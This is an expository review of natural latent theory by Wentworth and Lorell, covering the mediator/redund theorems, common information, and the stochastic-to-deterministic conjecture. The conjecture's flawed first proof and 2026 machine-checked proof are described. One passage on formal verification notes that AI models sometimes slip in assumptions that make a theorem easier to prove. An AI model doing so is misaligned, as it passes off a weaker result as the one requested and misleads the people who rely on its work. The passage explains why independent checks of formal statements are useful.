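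The main claim is that redundant information contains every telephone summary. Let F be a summary of X(0) that keeps everything relevant to X(∞). For any sequence of non-overlapping nested blankets with limit f∞, there should be a function G, depending on the sequence, such that f∞ = G(F). Resampling one variable changes at most one blanket, and you can recover f∞ from the blankets further out, so the resampling doesn't change f∞. Chan, Lang and Jenner reported this only as a sketch and were not sure it could be proved.

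Resampling one variable at a time also counts too much information as redundant. If a system consists of a thousand unrelated bits, each present in exactly two copies, all thousand bits pass the test, though nobody would call them an abstraction of the system. The obvious remedy is to resample several variables at once, but there is no principled way yet to choose how many.

Wentworth also told Chan, Lang and Jenner about a newer version of the telephone theorem that measures redundancy about a separate target Y. Suppose we remove variables one at a time, always taking the one whose removal loses the most information about Y. If Y has 3 bits of entropy and there are 1,000 variables, the losses cannot add up to more than 3 bits, so some removal must lose at most 0.003 bits. At that step, removing any other single variable would have lost no more. The hypothesis, as the appendix describes it,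 is that interesting abstractions are found at such plateaus. Some plateaus, however, contain no information about Y. If a single variable holds all of it, for example, the first removal leaves none.

### The minimal latent variable

Later in 2022 Wentworth tried another approach, starting from the mediators of the first section, the latent variables that make X₁, …, Xₙ conditionally independent. A mediator Λ* is minimal if every other mediator Λ contains all the information that Λ* has about the data, meaning that Λ* → Λ → X is a Markov chain. The intuition is that minds may use extra detail in their latents, but they all need the information in Λ*.

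The link to redundancy comes from the fact that all the variables except Xᵢ together form a mediator. Once you know them, only Xᵢ remains uncertain. Because Λ* is minimal, those other variables must contain all the information Λ* carries about the data. This holds for each i, so the information in Λ* survives when you resample any single variable, and Λ* should be a function of F. Chan, Lang and Jenner again called the argument informal and asked for a more precise version.

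A minimal latent does not always exist. The noisy bit pair, for example, has none. Alice's latent, X, and Bob's latent, Y, are each mediators, so a minimal latent could contain only information that is fully present in X alone and also in Y alone. All four combinations of X and Y are possible, so the intersection axiom applies and implies that such a latent is independent of both bits. But then it cannot explain why the bits agree nine times in ten. Wentworth suggested weakening the requirement in very large systems, so that each variable may stay dependent on a few others. According to the appendix, the theory still needed a proof that minimal latents exist in some large, realistic setting, to show that it is not empty.

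All three definitions are clearest when information is either perfectly conserved or completely lost. Wentworth and Lorell later said that a major missing piece had been a way to handle approximation, which their natural latents provide.

### The Koopman–Pitman–Darmois episode

After you find a summary, the probabilities given that summary could still be extremely complicated. Wentworth hoped that an old theorem in statistics would show that they are not.

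To estimate the mean and variance of a normal distribution from a thousand independent samples, you need only two numbers, the sum of the samples and the sum of their squares. Most families of distributions have no such fixed-size sufficient statistic. In the 1930s Koopman, Pitman and Darmois proved that, under certain conditions, the ones that do are those of exponential form:

P(x₁, …, xₙ|θ) = (1/Z(θ)) × exp(U(θ) · Σ g(xᵢ)) × h(x₁) ⋯ h(xₙ).

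Here the unknown θ and the data interact only through the short list of totals Σ g(xᵢ), and Z(θ) makes the probabilities add up to one. Without the conditions, the distribution need not have this form. For numbers drawn uniformly between 0 and θ, the largest observation is a sufficient statistic, but the distribution does not have exponential form because the range of possible values depends on θ.

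Wentworth's generalization drops the assumption that the samples are independent and identically distributed. It requires only that the variables form a sparse network, in which each interacts directly with just a few others. If a D-dimensional sufficient statistic exists, the distribution has the exponential form except for a limited set of variables. If each variable's Markov blanket contains at most k variables, there are fewer than k²D exceptions. For a ten-dimensional summary of 100,000 variables with k = 6, fewer than 360 variables are exceptions. Chan, Lang and Jenner wrote out a formal proof, but some regularity conditions still need to be clarified.

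To apply this to abstraction, Wentworth wanted to treat X(0) as θ, X(∞) as the data, and the redundant information F as the sufficient statistic. Abstractions would then have a standard form that a program could store as a list of features and weights instead of as arbitrary distributions. This required F to be low-dimensional and X(∞) to form a sparse network given X(0). A separate theorem about resampling was supposed to establish the second condition, and in 2022 Wentworth was hopeful about a full proof.

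The proof of that separate theorem was wrong. By the time of the 2023 review, Wentworth had told Chan, Lang and Jenner that he thought the whole linking statement was 80% likely to be false. The generalized theorem is unaffected, but nobody had shown that it applies to abstractions. The problem also affected the resampling definition, because Wentworth had used the same claim about sparse networks to argue that distant parts of a system become independent once you know the redundant information.

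## The natural latent theorems

In the noisy bit pair example, Alice, Bob and Carol make identical predictions with three different latent variables, none of which is a function of another. In their September 2025 paper, Wentworth and Lorell consider the case where Alice and Bob each have a probabilistic model of the same observables and the two models make the same predictions. They ask under what conditions Alice can be sure that her latent is a function of Bob's, whichever latent Bob uses. If it is, anyone who knows the value of Bob's latent can in principle work out the value of Alice's, which is roughly the minimum needed to translate between their concepts.

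They prove that Alice's latent must be a natural latent, and that this condition is sufficient. The core of the proof takes a few lines.

### Mediators and redunds

We divide the observables into two parts, X₁ and X₂. Wentworth and Lorell usually picture them as far apart in space or time, though the mathematics doesn't require this. A latent M is a mediator if X₁ and X₂ are independent given M. Its mediation error is I(X₁;X₂|M), the dependence between them that remains given M.

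A latent R is a redund if there are functions f₁ and f₂ such that

R = f₁(X₁) = f₂(X₂)

with probability 1. Its redundancy error is the larger of H(R|X₁) and H(R|X₂). Wentworth and Lorell's example is the colour of a bicycle in a photograph cut into small patches, insofar as any one patch is enough to tell you the colour.

A mediator must contain everything that X₁ and X₂ share, but it may contain more. A complete record of X₁, for instance, is always a mediator. A redund may contain only what each observable fully reveals, and because it may contain no information at all, a constant is always a redund. A natural latent is both a mediator and a redund, so it must contain all of the shared information and nothing more.

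### Why a mediator determines every redund

If the same piece of information can be recovered from X₁ alone and from X₂ alone, it must have come through the mediator, so it should also be recoverable from the mediator.

To make this exact, let M have mediation error δ and let R have redundancy error ε. The claim is that

H(R|M) ≤ δ + 2ε.

Start with the uncertainty about R once you know M, and split it into the part that X₁ would remove and the part that would remain:

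H(R|M) = I(R;X₁|M) + H(R|M,X₁).

The last term is at most H(R|X₁), because knowing M as well cannot make R more uncertain, and H(R|X₁) is at most ε. For the other term, bring in X₂. The pair (R, X₂) has at least as much information about X₁ as R alone, and the chain rule splits that information in two:

I(R;X₁|M) ≤ I(R,X₂;X₁|M) = I(X₂;X₁|M) + I(R;X₁|M,X₂).

The first term on the right is the mediation error δ. The second is at most H(R|X₂), the uncertainty about R that remains once X₂ is known, and so it is at most ε. Adding up all the terms gives a bound of δ + 2ε. If both errors are zero, M determines R completely.

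The post *(Approximately) Deterministic Natural Latents* derives the same bound with diagrams. It starts from X₁ ← M → X₂ and applies the dangly bit lemma twice to attach one copy of R to X₁ and another to X₂. Dropping X₁ and X₂ leaves R ← M → R, which means M determines R.

When M belongs to Bob's model and R to Alice's, H(R|M) refers to a joint distribution that neither model specifies. The proof works for any joint distribution in which each latent keeps its original relation to the observables. If R is an exact redund, Bob's model already determines the joint distribution of R and M, because R = f₁(X₁) and his model includes X₁.

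### Two batches of coin flips

A coin has an unknown bias M, and before the first flip every value of M between 0 and 1 is equally likely. Someone flips the coin 1,000 times, giving a batch of results X₁, and then another 1,000 times, giving X₂. Let R be the median of X₁, which is whichever side came up more often in that batch.

Given the bias, the batches are independent, so the mediation error is zero. The first batch determines R exactly and the second nearly does. Wentworth and Lorell add up the remaining uncertainty over all 1,001 × 1,001 combinations of head counts and get 0.058 bits. As a rough check, they note that a thousand flips locate the bias to within about 0.03, so the median is in doubt only if the bias lies within 0.03 of one half. This happens with probability of about 0.06 and leaves roughly one bit of uncertainty, which averages to about 0.06 bits.

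The theorem therefore implies that the bias determines the median to within 0 + 2 × 0.058, or about 0.12 bits. Keeping the two redundancy errors separate halves this bound, because H(R|X₁) is zero. The true value of H(R|M) is about 0.041 bits, so the simple bound is about three times too large. In more familiar terms, the two batches have different medians about 1.8% of the time.

The median is a good redund but a poor mediator. The two batches share about 3.9 bits of information, because each is a fairly precise measurement of the same bias, and the median accounts for only 0.94 bits. Someone who knows that the first batch had more heads than tails can still learn a lot about the second batch by finding out whether the margin in the first was 20 flips or 600.

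### More than two observables

The proof uses only two observables. If two out of a hundred observables each determine R, you can ignore the other 98. Often, though, no single observable determines anything of interest. One roll of a die gives almost no information about its bias, so over 1,000 separate rolls the bias is far from being a redund in the strict sense.

Wentworth and Lorell therefore use a weaker condition for such cases, namely that any 999 of the rolls give nearly the same estimate. But two sets of 999 rolls overlap almost entirely, and the argument above relied on two separate ends of a pipe. The repaired argument has to take the rolls one at a time and pay the redundancy error ε for each of them. With n rolls and an exact mediator, it gives

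H(R|M) ≤ (n + 1)ε.

This is nearly useless for 1,000 rolls, and the solution is again to group the rolls into two halves, so that the error is counted only twice. Each half must then determine R by itself, which 500 rolls do somewhat less well than 999, but this usually adds much less error than the grouping removes.

### Minimal, maximal and unique

A natural latent Λ is both a mediator and a redund. Every mediator determines every redund, so every mediator determines Λ, and Λ determines every redund. Λ is therefore the smallest mediator and the largest redund. If Λ′ is also a natural latent, each determines the other, so they differ only in how they label their values. If the conditions hold only approximately, each has at most δ + 2ε bits of entropy given the other, where δ is the larger of their two mediation errors and ε is the larger of their two redundancy errors.

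This fixes the problem with the minimal latents of 2022, at least when a natural latent exists. You can check mediation and redundancy for a single latent without comparing it with every other mediator.

Uniqueness depends on the strict form of redundancy, in which each observable nearly determines the latent's value. An earlier, stochastic version by Wentworth and Lorell required only that, once you know one observable, the other adds almost no information about the latent. If the observables are two batches of flips of the same coin, the coin's bias paired with the rainfall in Honolulu on a certain day in 2033 is as good a natural latent under the stochastic version as the bias alone, because neither batch gives any information about the rainfall. The pair doesn't qualify under the strict version, because no number of flips reveals the rainfall.

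### The translation theorem

Assume now that Alice and Bob agree on the distribution of X₁ and X₂, and that each has a latent that mediates between X₁ and X₂. Wentworth and Lorell's main theorem is that Alice's latent is natural if and only if it is a function of Bob's, whichever mediating latent Bob has.

One direction is the minimality result again. If Alice's latent is natural, any mediator determines it, and Bob's latent is a mediator.

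For the other direction, Alice's guarantee must cover every mediator Bob might use. Bob might use X₁, as Alice did with the noisy bit pair, so her latent must be a function of X₁. He might instead use X₂, so her latent must also be a function of X₂. These two requirements define a redund. If the conditions hold only approximately, a guarantee to within ε bits implies a redundancy error of at most ε, and a redundancy error of ε gives a guarantee to within 2ε if Bob's latent mediates exactly.

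The theorem has to assume that Alice's latent is a mediator, because the guarantee doesn't imply it. A constant is a function of anything Bob could have, so it translates perfectly, but it is useless as a concept. The median in the coin example has the same problem to a lesser degree. A latent satisfies the guarantee exactly when it is a redund. A person's concept is recoverable from a machine's latent if the concept is a redund and the machine's latent is a mediator. Requiring Alice's latent to be a mediator as well ensures that it leaves out nothing that X₁ and X₂ share.

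Letting Bob's latent be X₁ also shows that "is a function of" can be a weak claim. If Bob stores a complete record of every molecule in one part of a gas, the temperature is a function of his latent, even if he has never calculated it.

Wentworth and Lorell see a use for the theorem in science. A physicist whose theory correctly predicts two parts of the world can look for latents in it that are natural over those parts. Any later theory that makes the same predictions, and whose own latents explain all the interaction between the two parts, must then determine the earlier theory's natural latents, much as general relativity has to reproduce Newtonian gravity in the right limit.

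### When an exact natural latent exists

Two friends have dinner at the same restaurant, which is Thai or Italian with equal probability. Each independently orders one of two dishes that only that restaurant serves. Either order reveals the restaurant, and once you know the restaurant, one friend's order doesn't help you guess the other's. So the restaurant is an exact natural latent, with one bit of entropy.

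In every exact case, the redundancy condition requires f₁(X₁) = f₂(X₂), a deterministic constraint between the observables, and mediation requires X₁ and X₂ to be independent given this shared value. Conversely, if X₁ and X₂ are independent given the shared value of such a constraint, that value is a natural latent.

Information theorists studied both halves of this condition in the 1970s. Peter Gács and János Körner asked how much randomness two people can extract in common if one sees only X₁ and the other only X₂. The answer comes from a graph with a point for every value of each variable and a line between any two values that can occur together. If the two people always compute the same result, that result must be the same at both ends of every line, and so throughout each connected piece of the graph. The label of the piece is therefore the most they can agree on, and its entropy is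 the Gács–Körner common information. In the restaurant example, there are two pieces and the common information is one bit.

Aaron Wyner started from the other end and asked for the least information that a mediator can contain:

Wyner common information = the minimum of I(X₁,X₂;M) over all mediators M.

*The Lossy Common Information of Correlated Sources* (2014) relates both quantities to one communication problem. A sender who knows X₁ and X₂ transmits one shared message to two receivers and a private message to each, so that one receiver can reconstruct X₁ and the other X₂. Wyner's quantity is the size of the smallest shared message possible when the three messages together contain no more information than is needed to reconstruct both variables. The Gács–Körner quantity is the size of the largest shared message possible when each receiver gets no more information than it needs to reconstruct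 its own variable.

Mutual information always lies between the two.

| Observables | Gács–Körner | Mutual information | Wyner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two orders from the same restaurant | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| The noisy bit pair | 0 | 0.531 | 0.873 |
| Two normally distributed measurements with correlation 0.9 | 0 | 1.198 | 2.124 |

The post *two classical answers to what do two variables share* points out that an exact natural latent exists only when all three quantities are equal. In the second row, Carol's hidden bit is Wyner's optimal mediator. It contains 0.873 bits about a pair that shares only 0.531 bits, and a mediator usually has to contain more information about a pair than the pair shares.

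A little noise can reduce the Gács–Körner common information to zero. If two variables are identical copies of a fair bit, and the second is replaced with a fresh coin toss 1% of the time, the mutual information falls only from 1 bit to 0.955. But all four combinations are now possible, so the drawing becomes a single piece and the common information drops to zero. *An Elementary Completeness Proof for Secure Two-Party Computation Primitives* (2014) notes more generally that Gács–Körner common information is discontinuous, while Wyner's is continuous. Even with a million independent pairs and a small error allowed per pair, the amount that both people can extract is still close to zero bits per pair.

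### Approximate natural latents

In the 1% case, the first bit satisfies the approximate definition of a natural latent. It mediates exactly, and the second bit leaves only 0.045 bits of uncertainty about it. This error shrinks to zero as the noise does.

Wentworth and Lorell's physical examples also rely on approximate constraints. In a gas at equilibrium in a fixed container, any chunk with very many molecules gives a precise estimate of the temperature, so the estimates from different chunks nearly agree. Chaotic collisions make the detailed states of well-separated chunks nearly independent once you know the temperature. The temperature should therefore be close to a natural latent. If so, anything else that explains the dependence between two chunks, such as a complete history of all the molecules between them, must also contain the temperature. These arguments rest on physical intuition,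 and Wentworth and Lorell don't calculate the approximation errors.

Their other example is a Markov chain in which, over some number of steps, one part of the state almost certainly survives and the rest is thoroughly scrambled. The surviving part is then an approximate natural latent between the first state and the last. This improves on the telephone theorem, which covers only what survives forever. In the three-bit message from the game of telephone, the third bit stays almost intact for a hundred steps, but the limit excludes it. Between the original and step 20, the first and third bits of the original together have a mediation error of 0.0001 bits and a redundancy error of 0.021 bits, so the third bit counts as shared information over the distances at which it is useful.

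An error is small only if it is small relative to the information that the observables share. According to Wentworth and Lorell, two single flips of a coin of unknown bias have no good natural latent, because one flip is far too little to identify the bias. But if every bias is equally likely, the two flips share only 0.082 bits, so a constant latent has a redundancy error of zero and a mediation error of 0.082 bits. This is smaller than the 0.12 bits of the coin-median bound, even though the constant explains nothing.

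For some pairs there is also a limit to how small the errors can get. Csirmaz (2023), in *A short proof of the Gács-Körner theorem*, considers all the triples

I(X₁;Λ|X₂), I(X₂;Λ|X₁), I(X₁;X₂|Λ)

that different latents Λ can achieve for a given pair of variables with finitely many values. The third is the mediation error, and the first two can never exceed the redundancy errors H(Λ|X₂) and H(Λ|X₁). Csirmaz shows that the set of triples stays a positive distance away from (0, 0, 0) unless the pair has the structure of the restaurant example. So a pair either has an exact natural latent or has a floor below which no latent can push all its errors. The noisy bit pair has such a floor.

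The post *approximate natural latents have exact prices* connects the same three quantities by an identity that holds for every distribution:

I(X₁;Λ|X₂) + I(X₂;Λ|X₁) = I(X₁,X₂;Λ) − I(X₁;X₂) + I(X₁;X₂|Λ).

For an exact mediator, the last term is zero and I(X₁,X₂;Λ) is at least the Wyner common information. The two redundancy errors therefore add up to at least the gap between the last two columns of the table. For the noisy bit pair, the gap is 0.342 bits. For two normally distributed measurements with correlation ρ, the gap is log₂(1 + ρ), which approaches one bit, or half a bit for each measurement, as ρ approaches 1.

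This result is surprising because two almost identical measurements would seem to have an almost perfect shared concept. The biased die helps explain it. If Alice and Bob each see a long run of rolls, the exact bias mediates between the runs. But seeing Bob's run as well would double Alice's data and halve the variance of her estimate, giving her half a bit more information about the bias. The gain is the same however long the runs are, because a longer run determines more digits of the bias but still leaves the next digit only partly determined.

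One can give up some mediation by rounding. For the two batches of 1,000 flips, the latent could record which of several equal intervals contains the first batch's proportion of heads.

| Number of intervals | Redundancy error (bits) | Mediation error (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.06 | 2.9 |
| 5 | 0.21 | 1.8 |
| 10 | 0.44 | 1.0 |

More intervals explain more of the 3.9 shared bits, but the second batch then more often leaves you unsure which interval is right. Wentworth and Lorell avoid this problem in their die example by speaking of the bias "to reasonable precision", and the table shows the tradeoff involved in choosing a precision.

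For normal variables, latents that add noise can do better than rounding, but the larger of the two kinds of error cannot fall below about 0.18 bits at a correlation of 0.9, and this limit rises to about 0.21 bits as the correlation approaches 1. This may not matter much in practice. Two chunks of gas that each fix the temperature to nine digits share about 30 bits, so an error of a fifth of a bit is small by comparison. The limit does not apply to yes-or-no facts, as the bit with 1% noise shows. The *Introduction* to the same series of posts also cautions that the universe is not even approximately Gaussian.

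### The assumptions that do the work

The theorem concerns what Alice and Bob believe, and neither of their models has to be correct. X₁ and X₂ need to be independent given Alice's latent only in Alice's model, and given Bob's latent only in Bob's model. Three other assumptions are much more demanding.

Alice and Bob must divide the observables in the same way. Suppose they observe four bits, two of them copies of a fair bit a and two of them copies of an independent fair bit b. If each half of the data contains one copy of a and one of b, the natural latent is the pair (a, b). If one half contains both copies of a and the other both copies of b, the halves are independent and the natural latent is a constant. If Alice used the first division and Bob the second, they could make identical predictions about all four bits and each have a perfect natural latent, but Bob's would carry no information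 about Alice's. Wentworth and Lorell assume that the two can agree on a division.

The two agents must also make exactly the same predictions about the observables, because even a small disagreement can produce a large error. Wentworth and Lorell discuss this weakness in *Natural Latents Are Not Robust To Tiny Mixtures*. For example, suppose Alice believes that X₁ and X₂ are always the same random string of 10,000 bits, so that the string is an exact natural latent. Bob believes this too, except that he gives a probability of 0.001 to the two strings being unrelated. The KL divergence from Alice's distribution to Bob's is only 0.0014 bits. But Bob can use X₂ as his latent, and in his model X₂ leaves about 10 bits of uncertainty about X₁. This is an average. The translation is still perfect in 999 cases out of 1,000, but in the remaining case all 10,000 bits of X₁ are unknown. Real agents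 never agree exactly, so this is a serious gap in a theorem about translation between minds. A version of the theorem that uses program length in place of probability avoids part of the problem.

Finally, Bob's latent must be a mediator. Wentworth and Lorell say that someone building a generative model would typically aim for this, but a model can predict well without it. If Bob stored only a table of how often each combination of X₁ and X₂ occurs, his predictions would match Alice's exactly, but he would have no latent from which to recover hers. Bob's latent could also explain most of the dependence between X₁ and X₂ while another part of his model handles the rest. Each bit of dependence that his latent leaves unexplained adds one bit to the bound on H(R|M).

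## The conjecture that noisy natural latents can be replaced by deterministic ones

No number of flips is enough to determine a coin's exact bias. The translation theorem therefore covers rounded versions of the bias but not the exact bias, which is the variable a statistician would naturally choose. Wentworth and Lorell's older, stochastic definition of a natural latent does allow for the exact bias. In 2025 they conjectured that wherever a good stochastic natural latent exists, a deterministic one exists that is nearly as good, so little is lost by requiring latents to be deterministic. The question took sixteen months to settle, and the first published proof was wrong.

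### Two versions of redundancy

A latent Λ is a stochastic natural latent over X₁ and X₂, to within ε, if

I(X₁;X₂|Λ) ≤ ε, I(X₁;Λ|X₂) ≤ ε and I(X₂;Λ|X₁) ≤ ε.

It is a deterministic natural latent if

I(X₁;X₂|Λ) ≤ ε, H(Λ|X₂) ≤ ε and H(Λ|X₁) ≤ ε.

Deterministic and stochastic natural latents have the same mediation condition but different redundancy conditions. For a deterministic latent, H(Λ|X₂) must be small. This entropy equals I(X₁;Λ|X₂) plus H(Λ|X₁,X₂), the uncertainty about Λ that remains after seeing both observables. For a stochastic latent, only the first term must be small, so every deterministic natural latent is also a stochastic one.

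A reader of *(∃ Stochastic Natural Latent) Implies (∃ Deterministic Natural Latent)*, the 2025 post that announced the first proof, gave an everyday example in which the temperature affects whether your mirror fogs up and whether you have goose pimples. If you know the temperature, you learn nothing about your skin from the mirror. If you have seen the mirror, you learn almost nothing more about the temperature from your skin. The temperature is a stochastic natural latent, even though you can't work out its exact value from the mirror and your skin together. The deterministic substitute would be the coarser fact of whether the temperature is one at which mirrors fog. Another reader pointed out that this works only if the temperature threshold for fog is about the same as the one for goose pimples.

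The stochastic conditions are easier to test in data. They require each of the three variables to mediate between the other two, so a researcher can search a dataset for such triples. But they make translation between two minds harder to state. If Alice's latent contains noise that no observation can settle, Bob's latent can at best give the right probabilities for hers. She also has to assume something about how her noise relates to his. The older theorem, which *Stability of natural latents in information theoretic terms* restates alongside the newer one, assumed that the two latents are independent given the observables. Deterministic latents make this assumption unnecessary because the observables fix their values. In the comments on *$500 + $500 Bounty Problem* (2025), a post about a related conjecture, one author explained that simply switching to deterministic latents would probably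 have meant "assuming our way out of reality". Ordinary probabilistic models contain many latents that, like the bias, are not fixed by the observables.

### Why the exact case is easy

Suppose all three stochastic errors are zero. Then x₁ and x₂ give the same probabilities for Λ whenever they can occur together. These probabilities are constant throughout each connected piece of the Gács–Körner graph, so Λ is only a noisy signal of which piece the data are in, and it gives no further information about the data once the piece is known. Since X₁ and X₂ are independent given Λ, they are also independent given the label of the piece, and each of them determines that label. The label is therefore an exact deterministic natural latent.

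The argument fails for any positive error, because a little noise can join all the pieces into one. A proof for the approximate case must give a good way to separate the pieces for every distribution.

### The bounty and the first proof

On 21 April 2025 Wentworth and Lorell offered $500 for a proof that a stochastic natural latent with errors of at most ε implies a deterministic one with errors of roughly ε. They would accept a bound of 2ε or 3ε, provided it held for large errors as well as small ones. On 22 August they announced that they had found a proof themselves, and closed the bounty.

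Their proof first resampled the latent, replacing Λ with a new latent Λ′ drawn from the distribution of Λ given X₂ alone. X₁ then has no information about Λ′ given X₂, so one redundancy error is exactly zero. Next, they improved the latent until no error could fall without another rising. Finally, they merged any values of the latent that implied the same distribution over an observable. They argued that the latent at such an optimum behaves as in the exact case, and that the merged version is a function of each observable.

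The argument depended on the claim that resampling does not greatly increase the other redundancy error. *Resampling Conserves Redundancy (Approximately)* (2025) gave a bound of 9ε. The proof used the Hellinger distance, which is the straight-line distance between two distributions after you take the square root of every probability. When two distributions are close, their KL divergence in nats is about twice the squared distance. The proof went from the original predictions to the resampled ones in three steps, each with a length of at most √(ε/2) on average. The total distance is therefore at most 3√(ε/2), and twice the square of that is 9ε.

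To make sure that the distributions were close, Wentworth and Lorell diluted the latent by defining a new one, Γ, that reveals Λ with a small probability p and is blank otherwise. This multiplies all the errors by p, so it seemed enough to prove the bound for tiny errors. But the approximation needs the ratios between the two distributions' probabilities to be close to 1, and dilution leaves those ratios unchanged. If one distribution gives a value a probability of 1% and the other gives it 4%, diluting by a factor of a thousand produces 0.001% and 0.004%, which still differ by a factor of four.

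### How resampling fails

For example, let X₁ and X₂ be two alarms that are almost always silent. With probability b only X₂ sounds, with probability b both sound, and otherwise neither does. Let Λ be a copy of X₁. Then X₁ determines Λ, so the first redundancy error is 0. When X₂ sounds, which happens with probability 2b, it leaves one bit of uncertainty about Λ, so the second error is 2b bits.

Now resample Λ from X₂. Whenever X₂ sounds, Λ′ is a fair coin toss. If X₁ is silent, Λ′ = 1 is extremely unusual and happens only when X₂ has sounded, so Λ′ and X₂ carry a lot of information about each other. The new error is

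I(X₂;Λ′|X₁) ≈ (b/2) log₂(1/b),

which is about ¼ log₂(1/b) times the old one. If b is one in a trillion, the error grows by a factor of about 10, and if b is one in a trillion trillion, by a factor of about 20. There is no limit. (The published claim also required every combination of values to have positive probability, but giving the missing ones a small enough share makes no real difference.)

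A commenter on Lorell's later post identified the general reason. The original errors are averages under the original distribution, so combinations that almost never occur barely affect them. Resampling can make such a combination much more common. Here, X₂ sounding alone while the latent equals 1 was impossible before resampling and has probability b/2 afterwards.

The example refutes the resampling claim but not the conjecture, because the copy of X₁ is a deterministic natural latent with a total error of only 2b.

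Alfred Harwood and Jeremy Gillen found the flaw in October 2025. They had been working through the proof for practice and hoped to improve the bound, as they recount in *Small Steps Towards Proving Stochastic → Deterministic Natural Latent* (2026). The counterexample first looked like a numerical error, and one of them spent a day trying to trace it in the code. Wentworth and Lorell had seen similar cases and dismissed them as numerical errors. High-precision arithmetic confirmed that the counterexample was real, and with Lorell's help the pair found cases in which the error grows without bound.

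Wentworth and Lorell soon wrote that they were more than 80% confident that this was a "fundamental and fatal flaw" for a large part of their theory. That was too pessimistic, because the theorems in their September paper use deterministic latents from the start and never depended on the false step. But without that step, there was no longer any assurance that the paper's definition covered the noisy latents in ordinary models. Harwood and Gillen still expected someone to rescue the conjecture, because in their searches the best deterministic latent had always been within a factor of two of the best stochastic one.

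On 31 October Lorell repaired the resampling step by measuring error with the Jensen-Shannon divergence. According to *Resampling Conserves Redundancy & Mediation (Approximately) Under the Jensen-Shannon Divergence*, resampling reduces one redundancy error to zero and keeps each of the other two errors within five times the sum of the original three. The original conjecture, stated in KL divergence, remained open.

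### The bit pair and the search for a worst case

Two deterministic latents are available for any pair of observables X₁ and X₂. A constant latent has no redundancy error, and its mediation error is I(X₁;X₂). A latent that copies X₁ mediates perfectly, and its only error is a redundancy error of H(X₁|X₂). For the noisy bit pair, in which X₂ matches X₁ nine times in ten, the total error is 0.531 bits for the constant and 0.469 bits for the copy. No function of the two bits has a lower total error than the copy.

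A noisy latent can have a lower total error. Suppose that when the bits agree, Λ equals their common value 96% of the time and the opposite value 4% of the time, and that when they disagree, Λ is a fair coin toss. Its mediation error is 0.059 bits and each redundancy error is 0.105 bits, for a total of 0.269 bits. This is close to the minimum for a latent of this form, and the copy's total error is 1.75 times as large.

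Harwood and Gillen varied the noise and found that the ratio peaks at about 1.82, when the bits match about 89% of the time. At that point the constant and the copy fit equally poorly. Searches over pairs with three values each found no ratio above about 1.79, though the optimizer often got stuck, and larger cases were even harder to optimize. They took this as moderately strong evidence for the conjecture.

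Harwood and Gillen also tried to turn the pattern into a proof. The conjecture would follow if the error of every stochastic latent were at least some fixed fraction of the error of the constant or the copies, whichever is smaller. A commenter showed that no such bound holds in general. Take two strings of 2k random bits whose first halves are identical and whose second halves are unrelated. The shared half is a natural latent with zero error, but the constant and the copies each have an error of k bits. Harwood and Gillen had no good leads for a general proof, and guessed that an automated theorem prover might find one "in the next year or two".

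### The machine-checked proof

It took seven months. On 11 August 2026 Lorell published a proof in Lean, a programming language in which a small trusted program checks every step of a mathematical argument. He had spent about a month having AI models formalize the problem and search for a proof. The theorem concerns any X₁ and X₂ with finitely many values. For each such pair there is a function f(X₁,X₂) such that, for every latent Λ,

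total deterministic error of f ≤ C × total stochastic error of Λ,

where each total is the sum of the three errors and C is the same number for all distributions. Lorell proved this with C = 1771. He did not write the argument out in prose, joking that it was unfit "for even impolite human company".

A proof checker guarantees that a proof establishes the formal statement, but people still have to check that the formal statement is the one they meant. AI models sometimes add an assumption that makes a theorem easier to prove. An unusually good test was possible here because another researcher had written a formal version of the conjecture by hand before Lorell's proof appeared. Deriving that version from Lorell's files took only a small amount of connecting code. The researcher then ran the result through comparator, a tool that is harder to fool than Lean's standard checking. Anyone who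 accepts the handwritten statement and the checker can therefore accept the theorem without trusting anything an AI wrote. Other readers went through Lorell's own definitions and found them correct.

An extension of the theorem showed why such checks are worthwhile. One commenter used GPT-5.6 to prove a version for any number of observables, with a constant that depends on that number. After the proof compiled, the commenter noticed that it covered only the weak kind of redundancy, in which all the observables but one determine the latent. In the intended version, each observable alone determines the latent. A later update added proven bounds for both kinds and for every case in between.

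The constant soon fell to 698 and then to 96, and AI models again did much of the work. Lorell's experiments had suggested that the best possible constant was about 1.838, but a commenter then showed that it is at least 1.948, so the earlier numerical searches had missed the worst cases. The best constant therefore lies between 1.948 and 96, and Lorell expects it to be between 2 and 5. He would like a proof with a constant close to the true value because it would probably explain why the theorem holds. He wrote that a proof with a constant of 500 would likely rely on mechanisms that have little to do with that explanation.

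### Why the theorem adds the errors together

One reader wanted a stronger theorem, in which the deterministic latent mediates at least as well as the stochastic one and only the redundancy error can grow. Claude Opus 5 found a counterexample in the bit pair.

Let Λ reveal X with probability 0.1 and show a blank otherwise. The blank explains nothing, so Λ has a mediation error of 0.9 × 0.531 = 0.478 bits. Its redundancy error is 0.1 × 0.469 = 0.047 bits. A constant latent has a mediation error of 0.531 bits, slightly above the allowed limit. Every other function of the two bits has a total redundancy error of at least 0.469 bits, ten times that of Λ. If Λ instead reveals X with probability 0.001, the ratio is 1,000.

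The stronger version fails in this example because a noisy latent can mix two strategies in any proportion, whereas a function has to use just one. Lorell's theorem still holds because it concerns the total of all the errors, which is 0.525 bits for Λ and only 0.469 for the copy. The stronger version might also hold if the mediation error were allowed to grow by a modest factor, since the constant latent would then be allowed.

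### What a constant of 96 is worth

If each stochastic error is at most ε, their total is at most 3ε, so a constant of 96 guarantees only that each deterministic error is at most 288ε. The bounty was for a bound of something like 3ε.

For the two batches of 1,000 coin flips, the exact bias has a total stochastic error of about one bit, half a bit for each batch, so the theorem guarantees a deterministic latent with a total error of at most 96 bits. But the batches share only 3.9 bits of information, and a constant latent has a total error no larger than that. Sorting the first batch's proportion of heads into ten intervals gives a latent with a total error of about 1.4 bits. The shared information grows by only half a bit each time the batches double in length, so the guaranteed bound would not fall below the constant latent's error until each batch had more than 10⁵⁸ flips. The guarantee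 is equally uninformative for two chunks of gas that share 30 bits about their temperature. If the theorem's constant were 2, the guarantee would be useful in both cases.

Even a factor of 96 can be informative for larger systems. Suppose two files share 1,000 bits, each has another 1,000 bits of its own, and some noisy latent has a total error of one bit. The constant and the copies each have an error of about 1,000 bits, so a guarantee of 96 bits is an improvement, while the original guarantee of 1,771 bits was not.

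The theorem's main value for now is qualitative. Any finite constant means that if the stochastic errors in a series of systems shrink to zero, the best deterministic errors shrink to zero too. The replacement also keeps nearly everything the noisy latent had to say about the data. Writing Γ for f(X₁,X₂), two applications of the chain rule give

I(X₁,X₂;Λ|Γ) ≤ I(X₁;X₂|Γ) + I(X₁;Λ|X₂) + I(X₂;Λ|X₁).

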